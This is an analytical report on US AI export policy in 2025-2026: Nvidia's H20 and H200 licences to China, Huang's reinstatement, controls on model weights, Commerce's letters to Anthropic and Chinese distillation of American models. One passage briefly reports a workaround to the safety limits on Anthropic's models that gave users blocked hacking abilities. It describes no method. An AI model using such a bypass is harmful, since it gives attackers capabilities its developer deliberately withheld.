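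None of these polls measured how much people care. When most voters agree on an issue but few change their vote over it, politicians can act on it but don't have to. That describes Congress better than Trump, because members of both parties could support chip limits without much fear of their voters, while Trump allowed the H200 sales despite the views of Republicans.

### The midterm exit poll

The 2026 midterm exit poll is weak evidence about chip exports, although AI and data centres featured prominently in it. In NBC's version, 23% of voters said data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Seventy-six per cent opposed building one in their community. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reported a similar result, but the two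 networks' figures are probably not independent, because the polling firm SSRS conducted the exit poll for a consortium of news organisations (Asianet Newsable, *Voters Send Sharp Warning As Economic Anxiety Shapes Outcomes*, 2026).

Lau and colleagues inferred from this that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI policy. That may be right for electricity prices and the siting of data centres. Voters worry about data centres mainly because of their effect on electricity bills, and people also object to job losses and the strain on local resources. An export licence for a buyer in China does not directly change any of these things. Someone who opposes a data centre nearby could want Nvidia's chips kept from China, or be glad to see them installed anywhere else. If local opposition slowed American construction enough, chipmakers would have more reason to look for buyers abroad.

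The question also let voters call many things important, and nearly nine in ten said the cost of living was a crucial or major factor. When NBC asked voters in October to name the most important issue facing the country, 3% chose AI data centres. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that 3% is high for a subject nobody would have named in 2024, and that worry about electricity bills is part of the wider anger over prices. Both points are fair, and they make data centres a real issue in the election, but one tied to household costs rather than to China.

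Votes on local measures are firmer evidence because people were voting only on data centres. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that 41 such measures were on ballots in ten states on election day, and that voters sided against the industry in all but one. Reason counted two exceptions. Support for particular candidates is harder to interpret. CBS News found that most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans. Reason reported that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not, perhaps because their opponents had adopted the same position.

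There was no comparable ballot measure on chip exports. The election gave control of Congress to a party whose leaders want tighter limits, but the exit poll provides no evidence that voters chose the party for that reason.

### Shareholders as a constituency

Trump explained Huang's return mainly in terms of the economy. Romm, Ember and Smith reported in *Jensen Huang's return shows the lengths Trump will go* that Nvidia regained about $1 trillion in value on the day of the reinstatement, roughly what it had lost after Huang resigned. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose about 4.7% the same day. CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* puts the loss from the whole scandal at $1.5 trillion.

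When CNBC asked Trump whether the stock market had influenced him, he said "Probably so, but the bigger impact was the long term". By 1 December he was claiming to have prevented a "market collapse" (Casiano and Sorace, 2026, *Trump says he averted 'market collapse' by pressing Nvidia to reinstate Huang*). In a New York Post opinion column, *Trump wanted to rescue the stock market with Huang return*, Gasparino (2026) reported that technology and Wall Street executives had called the White House over the weekend to ask for Huang's return. An unnamed executive with ties to both the White House and Nvidia told Gasparino that the sell-off was enough to make Trump push harder.

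Trump also said he feared that a Chinese company would hire Huang. This seems a weaker reason, because Huang's fortune is in Nvidia stock and, since October 2022, BIS has restricted what Americans may do to help Chinese factories make advanced chips. Trump had personal motives too. He sympathised with a man who had lost his job over an affair, according to Madhani and Rugaber, and his own holding of Nvidia stock had grown roughly tenfold or more during 2025. Because all these motives favoured the same action, the share price can't be isolated as the cause. But Trump himself acknowledged that motive, and the timing fits, since his effort intensified as the shares fell.

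Nvidia's share price matters to a president because so much of the economy now depends on AI. The largest technology companies have spent about $800 billion in 2026 on data centres and equipment for them. Madhani and Rugaber cite Columbia economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that investment from 2025 to 2032 could total $10.3 trillion, about 3.6% of the American economy. Rising share prices have also encouraged households to spend more. The richest tenth of families own about 85% of stock wealth, so they would lose most in a crash, but it would also hurt others through their retirement accounts and through slower hiring if the rich cut their spending. After Huang's resignation, some economists worried that a continued fall in share prices would slow growth.

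No arms maker has put this kind of stock market pressure on a president. In 1992 General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas could threaten Bush with layoffs in Texas and Missouri, but neither was large enough for its shares to drag down the whole market. Nvidia's shareholders are spread across the country, so unlike those companies' workers, they have no particular members of Congress to represent them. Their pressure falls on the president, whom voters tend to hold responsible for the economy. Trump has long treated the stock market as a measure of his presidency, and Madhani and Rugaber report that it has also shaped his decisions on tariffs and the war with Iran.

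It is less clear whether shareholder pressure affects export licensing. Nvidia's shares fell about 7% on the day after the company disclosed the block on H20 sales in April 2025, but the administration did not lift the block until three months later. By then, Huang had made his case to Trump in person and the shares had more than recovered.

Investors also have little at stake in the current China licences, because Nvidia has already told them to expect no revenue from China. Its share price should therefore not fall much when Washington refuses a licence. Investors would gain more if the government opened China's whole AI market, but that would require Blackwell sales, which Trump has refused to allow. The defence package's ban on those chips thus takes away little that shareholders had been counting on.

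The stock market may have affected exports indirectly by influencing who runs Nvidia. Trump's concern for the share price helped to put Huang, the industry's best-known advocate of exports, back in charge after 11 days away. While he was gone, the company appeared to reconsider its H200 sales to China, according to The Korea Times. A week after his return, he was again arguing to lawmakers against a ban on all chip sales.

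To persuade the board, officials also assured Nvidia that Huang was not a national security risk, Trump said. Congressional inquiries into Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive were still under way. That assurance is the closest known link between the share price and a security judgement. But Lau and colleagues reported that the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies to the Entity List on the day the board reinstated Huang, so the administration was not protecting everyone involved.

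Nidhi Hegde of the American Economic Liberties Project, a left-leaning group that campaigns against corporate concentration, told the New York Times that the administration had come to see Nvidia as "too big to fail". A case against Nvidia would test that claim, because a penalty severe enough to deter the company could also move the whole stock market. Blacklisting a Singapore cloud company costs Nvidia's shareholders too little to test it.

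## Pressure over the export of model weights

Trump said the stock market was one reason he wanted Jensen Huang back at Nvidia. People familiar with the discussions told reporters that Trump also wanted this because he and Vice President JD Vance saw Huang as a protector of American open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The government's one general control on exports of weights, which it never enforced, raised problems that officials had faced with encryption software in the 1990s.

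### Why weights are harder to license than chips

An exporter has to make and ship every chip it sells, so officials can count chips, inspect them abroad and sometimes seize them. Anyone who has a weights file can easily copy it, and a thief can take a copy and leave the original in place. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta published in July 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one portable drive.

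If BIS revokes a chip licence, it can stop further shipments. Revoking a licence for model weights achieves little once the buyer has the file, unless the buyer deletes it. Publishing weights is even harder to reverse, because the developer cannot know who has downloaded a copy. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an article on the forum LessWrong, concludes that nobody can meaningfully control weights after publication.

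Chip controls still limit what someone can do with a copy of a model's weights, since serving a large model to many users takes many chips. They are less effective against someone who needs the model for only a few tasks, such as planning a cyberattack.

### Encryption software in the 1990s

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the end of 1996, the State Department controlled strong encryption as a munition under the Arms Export Control Act because American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications. Encryption strength is usually measured by key length in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. Under a 1992 arrangement, software companies could usually export mass-market programs with 40-bit keys, so some sold a weaker version abroad.

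Export controls on encryption worked badly against individuals. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread overseas. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years, though a conviction would not have retrieved the copies, and dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges.

The rules also treated printed code differently from code on disk. The State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a textbook containing the source code of several encryption programs, but required a licence for a diskette containing the same code. Karn sued and lost in the trial court.

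As a graduate student in California, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program, and the State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish it. He sued in 1995 with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, arguing that code is speech and that the licence requirement was censorship. A federal judge agreed, and in May 1999 an appeals court upheld the decision by two votes to one. The full court then withdrew that opinion by agreeing to rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing.

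Software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign makers of stronger products. Representative Bob Goodlatte, a Virginia Republican, sponsored a bill to lift export controls on most encryption products, and more than half the House cosponsored it. The bill never reached a floor vote, partly because committees sympathetic to the intelligence agencies and the police rewrote it.

President Clinton's administration gave way in stages:

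| Date | What companies could export without a licence for each sale |
| --- | --- |
| December 1996 | Products with 56-bit keys, if the company promised to build in "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a spare key |
| December 1998 | Products with 56-bit keys after one government review, without key recovery; stronger ones for some industries |
| January 2000 | Retail products with keys of any length after one review; published source code after notice to the government |

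The first of these changes also moved commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Companies gained the most by 2000, since they could sell strong products almost everywhere. Researchers and civil-liberties groups won the freedom to post source code online. In April 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code. No ruling that the licensing system itself was unconstitutional survived on appeal. The government gave up key recovery but kept its reviews, some reporting requirements and the ban on exports to countries it listed as sponsors of terrorism.

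Several pressures peaked at the same time, so it is hard to say which was decisive. The administration announced the final relaxation in September 1999, four months after Bernstein's victory. By then Goodlatte's bill had majority support, and Vice President Al Gore was seeking the technology industry's backing for his presidential campaign. The technical case for the old limits had also collapsed. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation had used a machine costing less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

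Like encryption software, model weights are easy to copy and have foreign substitutes. But a competent programmer can write a strong encryption program from a published description, whereas training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of money. Withholding weights can therefore delay a rival in a way that withholding encryption code could not. The free-speech claim is also less certain for weights. Programmers write and read source code, but weights are billions of numbers that training produces and no one reads. A court might still protect their publication as a way of sharing research, but the encryption cases do not settle the question.

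### The ENFORCE Act and the 2024 report on open weights

In May 2024 Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the ENFORCE Act with members of both parties. ECRA, the law behind the chip controls, allows BIS to control technology but did not mention AI models, and published information mostly falls outside the export rules. The bill would have given Commerce express power to control AI systems that could, for example, help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. It would also have let Commerce stop Americans from working with foreigners on such systems.

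The committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3, but it never became law. Supporters of open models feared that a future administration could use the bill to forbid their publication. The fear was reasonable because the bill defined AI systems by what they could do and did not exempt models that a developer meant to publish.

In July 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications policy agency, NTIA, recommended against restricting widely available model weights for the time being. Its report, which President Biden had requested, advised the government to collect evidence about their risks and prepare to act if the evidence changed. The report listed Meta, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral among the developers that had released such weights, along with two non-profit research groups, but noted that the released models were not always their developers' most advanced.

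### Category 4E091

BIS issued its control on weights six months later, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which put them in a new category, 4E091. BIS explained in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that a model's design and supporting code are often public or easy to reconstruct, so the weights are the part worth protecting. It wanted the most advanced American weights to leave the country only under strict security.

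The category covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, which are single calculations such as multiplications. The count included training after the main run, according to the National Law Review. BIS used the number of operations as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

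To estimate the operations in a main training run, researchers multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data, and then by six. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

405 billion × 15.6 trillion × 6 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is a little over a third of the threshold, so the model would have escaped the control even if Meta had kept its weights private. A closed model with one trillion weights, trained on 30 trillion tokens, would have been above the line:

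1 trillion × 30 trillion × 6 = 1.8 × 10^26

The developer of this second model would have needed permission to send its weights anywhere in the world. But the *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) contained a general permission for companies based in the United States or 18 partner countries, provided that they met security standards. An American cloud company could have stored the weights in its own data centre in India without applying for a licence, while an Indian company would have had to apply and would have faced a presumption of denial. The rule also covered weights that foreign developers produced abroad on controlled chips. Foreign customers could still have used a model over the internet, since they would have received its answers but not its weights.

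Open-weight models were exempt however much computing power their developers had used. BIS judged that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks for the time being, and that the best closed models were more capable. The threshold for closed models was 10^26 operations or the number needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff explained in *The Parting Blow*. In the example above, the closed model would not have been controlled if matching the best published model had taken 2 × 10^26 operations.

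The rule did not limit this adjustment to American releases, so a Chinese developer could have loosened an American control by publishing a strong model. That would probably have happened by 2026. In July of that year, US government evaluators rated GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, as comparable to an American model released about six months earlier, according to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*. The control might then have covered little beyond the newest closed models.

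*The Open Weight Paradox* criticises BIS for trying to control weights and then exempting most of them. Because of the exemption, the rule did bind only companies that already kept their weights secret. However, it would have made those companies protect their weights against theft in foreign data centres, and their commercial interest in secrecy may not be enough to make them secure the weights against a foreign intelligence service.

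The rescission of November 2026 deleted category 4E091 and ended all of the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster lists two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule as surviving, a permission for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of American controls over foreign-made chips. The replacement rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is meant to limit Chinese firms' AI models only indirectly, by restricting the firms' access to computing power.

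### The letters to Anthropic

The government once used a licence requirement against particular models. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order applied worldwide and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

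Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that another American company had warned senior officials about a way around the safety limits on Anthropic's models. The method reportedly gave users access to hacking abilities that Anthropic had blocked. If those reports are right, one company's private warning to the government led to a worldwide restriction on another's product. The warning could have been sincere while also helping a competitor of Anthropic.

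Anthropic called the order disproportionate and said the same standard would keep nearly every new model off the market. Its engineers met Commerce officials on 15 June. A second letter, on 26 June, allowed Anthropic's foreign staff and approved partners to use Mythos. Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions. The government published nothing about the episode in the Federal Register.

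Lutnick's legal argument was new. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over a network was not an export, and firms had relied on that advice. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia to justify restrictions on every foreign person. Mayer Brown considers this unprecedented, though it accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside.

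The order worked only because Anthropic had kept the weights. Lutnick could not have cut off access to an open-weight model of the same ability, so licensing is most effective against companies that control access to their models. At a G7 summit lunch that month, with Trump and Amodei present, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned about a country that could "turn off the switch" overnight. Licensing may encourage foreign customers to choose models that Washington cannot cut off.

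### Chinese copying of American models

Someone can also copy much of a model's ability without taking its weights. In distillation, a developer trains another model on a strong model's answers, often at much lower cost. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, but American companies object when others use fake accounts to collect answers on a large scale. No weights cross a border, so a control like 4E091 would not have covered it.

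In April 2026 the Trump administration promised to act against foreign companies that exploited American models (Associated Press, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models*, 2026). That month Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require the government to identify offenders in China and Russia and consider putting them on the Entity List or imposing financial sanctions. Possible targets include the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (The Straits Times, *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*).

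The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill without objection (何, 2026, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*). Critics quoted in that article say the bill relies too much on breaches of a company's terms of service, which the company can rewrite at any time. They would limit it to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic copying. They also want a public summary of the evidence against each accused firm, because the government might otherwise depend on accusations from AI companies. This safeguard is sensible because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have an interest in penalties for cheaper rivals.

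The bill had still not become law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), a student article, urged Congress to pass it. Hansen expects the bill to keep new technology out of foreign hands. But it would more likely punish copying after the fact, and a firm that had hidden behind false accounts might do so again.

A bipartisan bill from October 2026 focuses more on prevention. According to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), it would have NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, write guidance on resisting distillation. Neither proposal would require a licence to export weights.

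### Who wants open weights

Nvidia's Jensen Huang wrote a public letter in 2026 urging the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. Microsoft, the data-analysis company Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz signed it, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Start-ups want models they can adapt without paying a large developer for each use, and their investors share that interest. Academic researchers want weights because they need them to examine a model directly.

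Nvidia benefits from open models because they spread demand for its chips beyond a few large developers. In August 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. It has also invested in Reflection AI, an American company that released its first open-weight model in October, according to The Standard's *Trump intervened in Nvidia reinstatement*.

Developers of closed models are more sceptical. Anthropic declined to sign Huang's letter, and Amodei argued that sufficiently capable open models could help people turn public information into biological weapons. OpenAI's executives have also expressed doubts, though the company has published the weights of some models. Both companies sell access to their models, so free alternatives threaten their business, but the security argument does not depend on their motives. The developer of a closed model can block a dangerous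 user or repair a safety failure after release, as Anthropic did with Fable, while the publisher of an open model cannot change the copies people already have.

Competition from China complicates the positions of security hawks, because restricting American open-weight models could push more users towards Chinese ones. Chinese developers lead in open-weight models, and American businesses use their models because they are cheap. In mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models.

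John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, cosponsored the ENFORCE Act in 2024. In November 2026 he and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked the administration to give American open-weight developers more computing power and to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models. Moolenaar can consistently support both the act and American open-weight developers, since a government might want the power to stop one dangerous release and still want most American models to spread. But publishers of open models now have allies among the people most likely to support export controls.

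The administration has mostly taken the publishers' side. In August 2026 it exempted open-weight models from its voluntary safety reviews of advanced AI. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* described the decision as a possible sign that the administration wanted more American open models. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering whether to include open models later. The exemption spares small developers some work, but it leaves out the models for which testing before release matters most.

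### Huang as a protector of open models

After Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, several news organisations reported that his support for open-weight models had helped persuade Trump and Vance to intervene. Reuters' sources described him as the protector of American open models. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump and JD Vance Lobbied NVIDIA to Reinstate Jensen Huang*, Politico's sources said the White House did not want American companies to rely on Chinese alternatives. *Too big to fail* (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt, 2026) also reported this motive, alongside fear for the economy and a belief that intelligence officials were persecuting Huang.

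All three accounts rely on unnamed sources, some of whom may have spoken to more than one outlet. The White House confirmed its support for open-weight models but did not comment on whether that was why Trump wanted Huang back. Trump talked mainly about the economy. Supporting American technology against China is also a more flattering explanation than rescuing the stock market, so officials had a reason to promote it.

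The motive is still plausible, especially for Vance, whose ties to Silicon Valley helped the administration deal with the board. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, feared that political trouble for Huang could lead to a crackdown on open weights. But others could defend them too. Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz also supported open models, and the administration had exempted them from its reviews months before the scandal.

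If the reports are right, Huang's position on weights helped restore the industry's strongest advocate of chip exports. Anthropic had warned the administration that chip exports and model weights were connected, because advanced Nvidia chips power the Chinese open models that are catching up with American ones. Congressional leaders still agreed on new limits on Nvidia's chip sales ten days after Trump's intervention.

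### Why there are few licence disputes over weights

BIS never enforced 4E091, so there are no approvals or refusals for Congress to investigate, and no lists of Chinese buyers like those the House committee released for chips.

Even with enforcement, there would probably have been few disputes. Nvidia loses a sale when BIS refuses a chip licence, so it has a reason to lobby over particular customers. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, sell access to their models and want to keep the weights secret, especially from Chinese competitors. The general permission would have covered most of their transfers to American cloud companies abroad. Publishers of open models would not have needed to apply for a licence.

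Most lobbying over weights has concerned general rules, such as the exemption for published models. Companies had little reason to contest the weights control separately while they were fighting the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule. Steptoe reports that some prominent AI and technology firms criticised the rule and others supported it, but the largest commercial stakes were in its limits on chips.

Unlike the weights control, Lutnick's order gave Anthropic a strong commercial reason to fight, because it cut off paying customers. But the company got Fable back after 19 days, so Congress had little time to intervene.

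## What happened to the H200 licences

The Commerce Department's decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China has unfolded over a year, whereas the department let Anthropic restore its Fable model after 19 days. People with a stake in the H200 decision have tried to influence the statute, the rule, the licences, their conditions and enforcement. Trump and Huang had already set much of the pattern in 2025, when they struck a bargain over Nvidia's weaker H20 chip.

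### The H20 and the first payment

The administration halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025). Huang had met Trump at the White House on 10 July. A few days later Nvidia announced that the government would soon grant licences, but neither side would say what the two men had discussed, according to The Next Platform's *The Art Of The GPU Deal* (2025).

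In August, Mint's *With billions at risk, Nvidia CEO buys his way out*, which carries The Wall Street Journal's reporting, described some of what happened. Huang had told Trump that restrictions would push Chinese companies towards self-reliance, and said Nvidia would invest as much as $500 billion in the United States. Beijing responded to the reversal by clearing a $35 billion deal it had held up for about a year, involving American makers of chip-design software, and by freezing an inquiry into one of Nvidia's past deals. Chinese officials hoped these moves would encourage Huang to keep lobbying Washington.

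At another White House meeting in August, Trump asked for 20% of Nvidia's chip sales to China in exchange for the licences. Huang countered with 15%, and Trump accepted. White House technology staff had not vetted the idea. NPR's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%* (2025) reports that Trump told a news conference he had said to Huang, "I want you to pay us as a country something". Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia would not discuss the terms and said only that it followed the government's rules.

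Investigators usually have to infer this kind of exchange from the order of events, but here the president said openly that he had sold a licence. He defended the sale on security grounds by calling the H20 "obsolete", but that would have justified granting the licence without a payment.

China then told its companies not to use the H20, citing security concerns, and Nvidia's licensed sales came to only about $60 million. Some analysts thought Beijing was holding out for a better chip, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Plans to Approve Export of Nvidia's H200 Chip to China*. Trump offered one four months later, but Beijing restricted purchases of it too, so bargaining can be only part of the explanation.

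### Blackwell refused, H200 allowed

Huang initially wanted permission to sell China Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200. He made the request in October 2025, and Trump planned to raise it with Xi Jinping when they met in South Korea on 30 October. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick all advised against it. Trump dropped the subject, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump Officials Torpedoed Nvidia's Push to Export AI Chips to China*, another Wall Street Journal report.

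Less than six weeks later, on 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China and other American chipmakers could do the same with comparable chips (Albergotti, *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*, 2025). Huang had lobbied hard for both chips. Lutnick told CNBC that Trump and Huang had discussed the H200 "more than a dozen times", according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Reportedly Spoke To Trump*.

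The main difference seems to have been support from Trump's advisers. Lutnick, who had opposed Blackwell sales, backed the H200, as did David Sacks, the president's AI adviser. They saw it as a compromise that would let Nvidia compete with Huawei without putting China ahead of the United States in AI. Huang's access to Trump was therefore not enough when nearly all the president's senior advisers opposed him, but he could win when they were divided.

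Officials had two main arguments for the sale. They expected licensed buyers to stay about 18 months behind the best chips while remaining "hooked" on American technology. They also thought China would receive too few H200s to matter, although they had not announced a limit, as Albergotti reported in *The biggest fear in the AI race* (2025). These arguments conflict, because a quantity too small to help Chinese AI developers would also be too small to keep them dependent on Nvidia or take much business from Huawei.

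Executives at American AI companies told Albergotti they feared that Chinese firms would use the chips to build cheap data centres around the world. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick that month about "potentially millions of chips" and asked for a briefing by 15 January on the evidence and analysis behind the decision (Moolenaar 2025). BIS's new rule took effect that day.

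### How the government collects 25%

The H20 payment was legally weak because ECRA forbids fees on licence applications and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Trump still wanted a share of H200 sales. Huang told a House committee under oath that Trump first asked for half, Huang offered 15%, and they settled on 25%. The Wall Street Journal reported on the transcript, and Minval Politika's *Трамп хотел от Nvidia половину выручки, но Хуанг сбил цену* summarised it.

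Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, warned the company that it could not lawfully hand over its profits to the government, according to a statement by Gregory Meeks in The New Republic's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*. On 14 January 2026 Trump instead imposed a 25% tariff on some AI chips under Section 232, a law that lets presidents restrict imports on national security grounds.

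The tariff covers two narrow ranges of chips, which Mondaq sets out:

| Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Chip that fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | Nvidia H200 |
| 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | AMD MI325X |

The tariff exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and government. In practice, it applies to chips that enter the United States and leave again.

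An H200 made in Taiwan would not normally pass through the United States on its way to China, but BIS's January rule gives exporters a reason to send it that way. The rule requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips before export, and it eases the review policy only for shipments from the United States. BIS still presumes denial for the same chips shipped to China from elsewhere, according to the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes the resulting route, in which TSMC makes the chips, American inspectors check them, customs collects the duty and Nvidia exports them.

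Sending the chips through the United States makes most sense as a way to collect the import tax. Testing them there does have a security purpose, since it can catch a chip that is more powerful than the exporter declared, and BIS can supervise an American laboratory more easily than a foreign one. But this does not explain why a chip that had passed its test should face a stricter policy if it left from Taiwan. On paper, the government taxes an import and charges nothing for the licence, but a court that looked at the whole arrangement could reasonably call it an export fee.

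### What the January rule required

According to JD Supra (2026), the rule implemented Trump's December announcement. It moved chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" would strengthen American technology (BIS, 2026).

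The conditions were long, and exporters had to certify most of them:

- American customers would have enough supply, with no delays to their orders.
- The computing power shipped to China would stay below half of that shipped to American customers.
- The Chinese buyer would have checks to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely.
- The exporter would identify remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

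The volume limit was generous enough that Nvidia could have applied to send China almost 500,000 H200s if American customers had received one million. That is hard to reconcile with the White House's expectation that sales would be too small to matter, though BIS could still approve fewer.

Nvidia praised the rule as a "thoughtful balance", while a group of Democratic senators objected that the chips could help China's armed forces and hackers, according to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*. The rule left officials to set the detailed conditions on each licence, which Nvidia had more opportunity to influence.

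### Chinese customers and the licence conditions

Around early 2026 Kessler sent Teter the conditions that officials proposed for H200 sales. Teter shared them with Chinese customers, including Alibaba and ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, and they sent back edits. He combined their views into one position, then joined a call with several US agencies at Kessler's request and presented it. This account comes from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), the Republican majority's summary of testimony Teter gave on 2 December.

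The testimony does not fully support the summary's heading for this part, which is that Chinese military companies "helped write" the conditions. Khaleej Times reported that it is not known whether Commerce adopted any of the edits. The label "Chinese military companies" also fits Tencent better than Alibaba and Baidu. Tencent was on the Pentagon's list of such companies at the time, but Alibaba and Baidu were on it only briefly that winter.

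Commerce replied that agencies have long discussed proposed conditions with licence applicants, and that the result was "a lengthy and robust set of licence conditions". That practice explains consulting Nvidia, the applicant, but it explains less well why officials wanted to hear from the Chinese buyers, whose conduct the conditions were meant to restrict. There could be an innocent reason, since a condition that no buyer will accept amounts to a refusal, and officials might want to know that in advance. Comparing the drafts from before and after the call would show whether the edits weakened the conditions.

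Semafor reported on a January call about the H200 terms, which may have been the same one. Teter told more than a dozen officials that he had discussed the subject with Trump and Huang, and that "He wants this to go fast", according to Freedom Bunker's repost of Semafor's account, *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). Officials wanted sellers to know who would use the chips through the cloud before shipping them, and to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand. Teter called the first requirement a deal-killer. Nvidia wanted to raise the vetting threshold to tens of thousands of chips.

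BIS said that agencies routinely work with companies on licence conditions and often change them for legitimate business reasons, and that Commerce, State, Defense and Energy all approve the final versions. That describes the procedure fairly, but an official who has just heard that the president wants speed may find it harder to object. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* also reported, citing three people, that Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

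Nvidia received its first H200 licences in February, according to IBTimes UK, two to three months after Trump's announcement. Nvidia has said the whole process took more than half a year, which could be true if it counts later licences or earlier talks. The first approvals still took much less time than the 210 days that exporters focused on China typically reported to CSIS.

### 3.4 million chips requested, 879,868 approved

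On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee, chaired by Brian Mast, published licensing records for Nvidia and AMD chips, using its power under ECRA to release confidential files. The committee called this the most detailed disclosure in the law's history (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority*, 2026). Outlook India (2026) reported that Trump met Xi in Shenzhen the same day.

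The two companies had asked to send China 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026. By 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 of them on 21 applications, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). That is about 26% of the request:

879,868 ÷ 3,400,000 ≈ 0.26

The committee drew attention to four buyers that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* compares what these buyers were approved for with what they had sought. The figures for other buyers in this table are the totals minus these four.

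| Buyer | Requested | Approved | Share approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | 100% |
| Alibaba | About 950,000 | 75,000 | About 8% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | 100% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | 100% |
| Other buyers | About 2.25 million | 607,868 | About 27% |
| Total | 3.4 million | 879,868 | About 26% |

The four companies together received 272,000 chips, about 31% of all the chips BIS approved. Chris McGuire, the former official who opposes all AI chip sales to China, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had done any serious security review.

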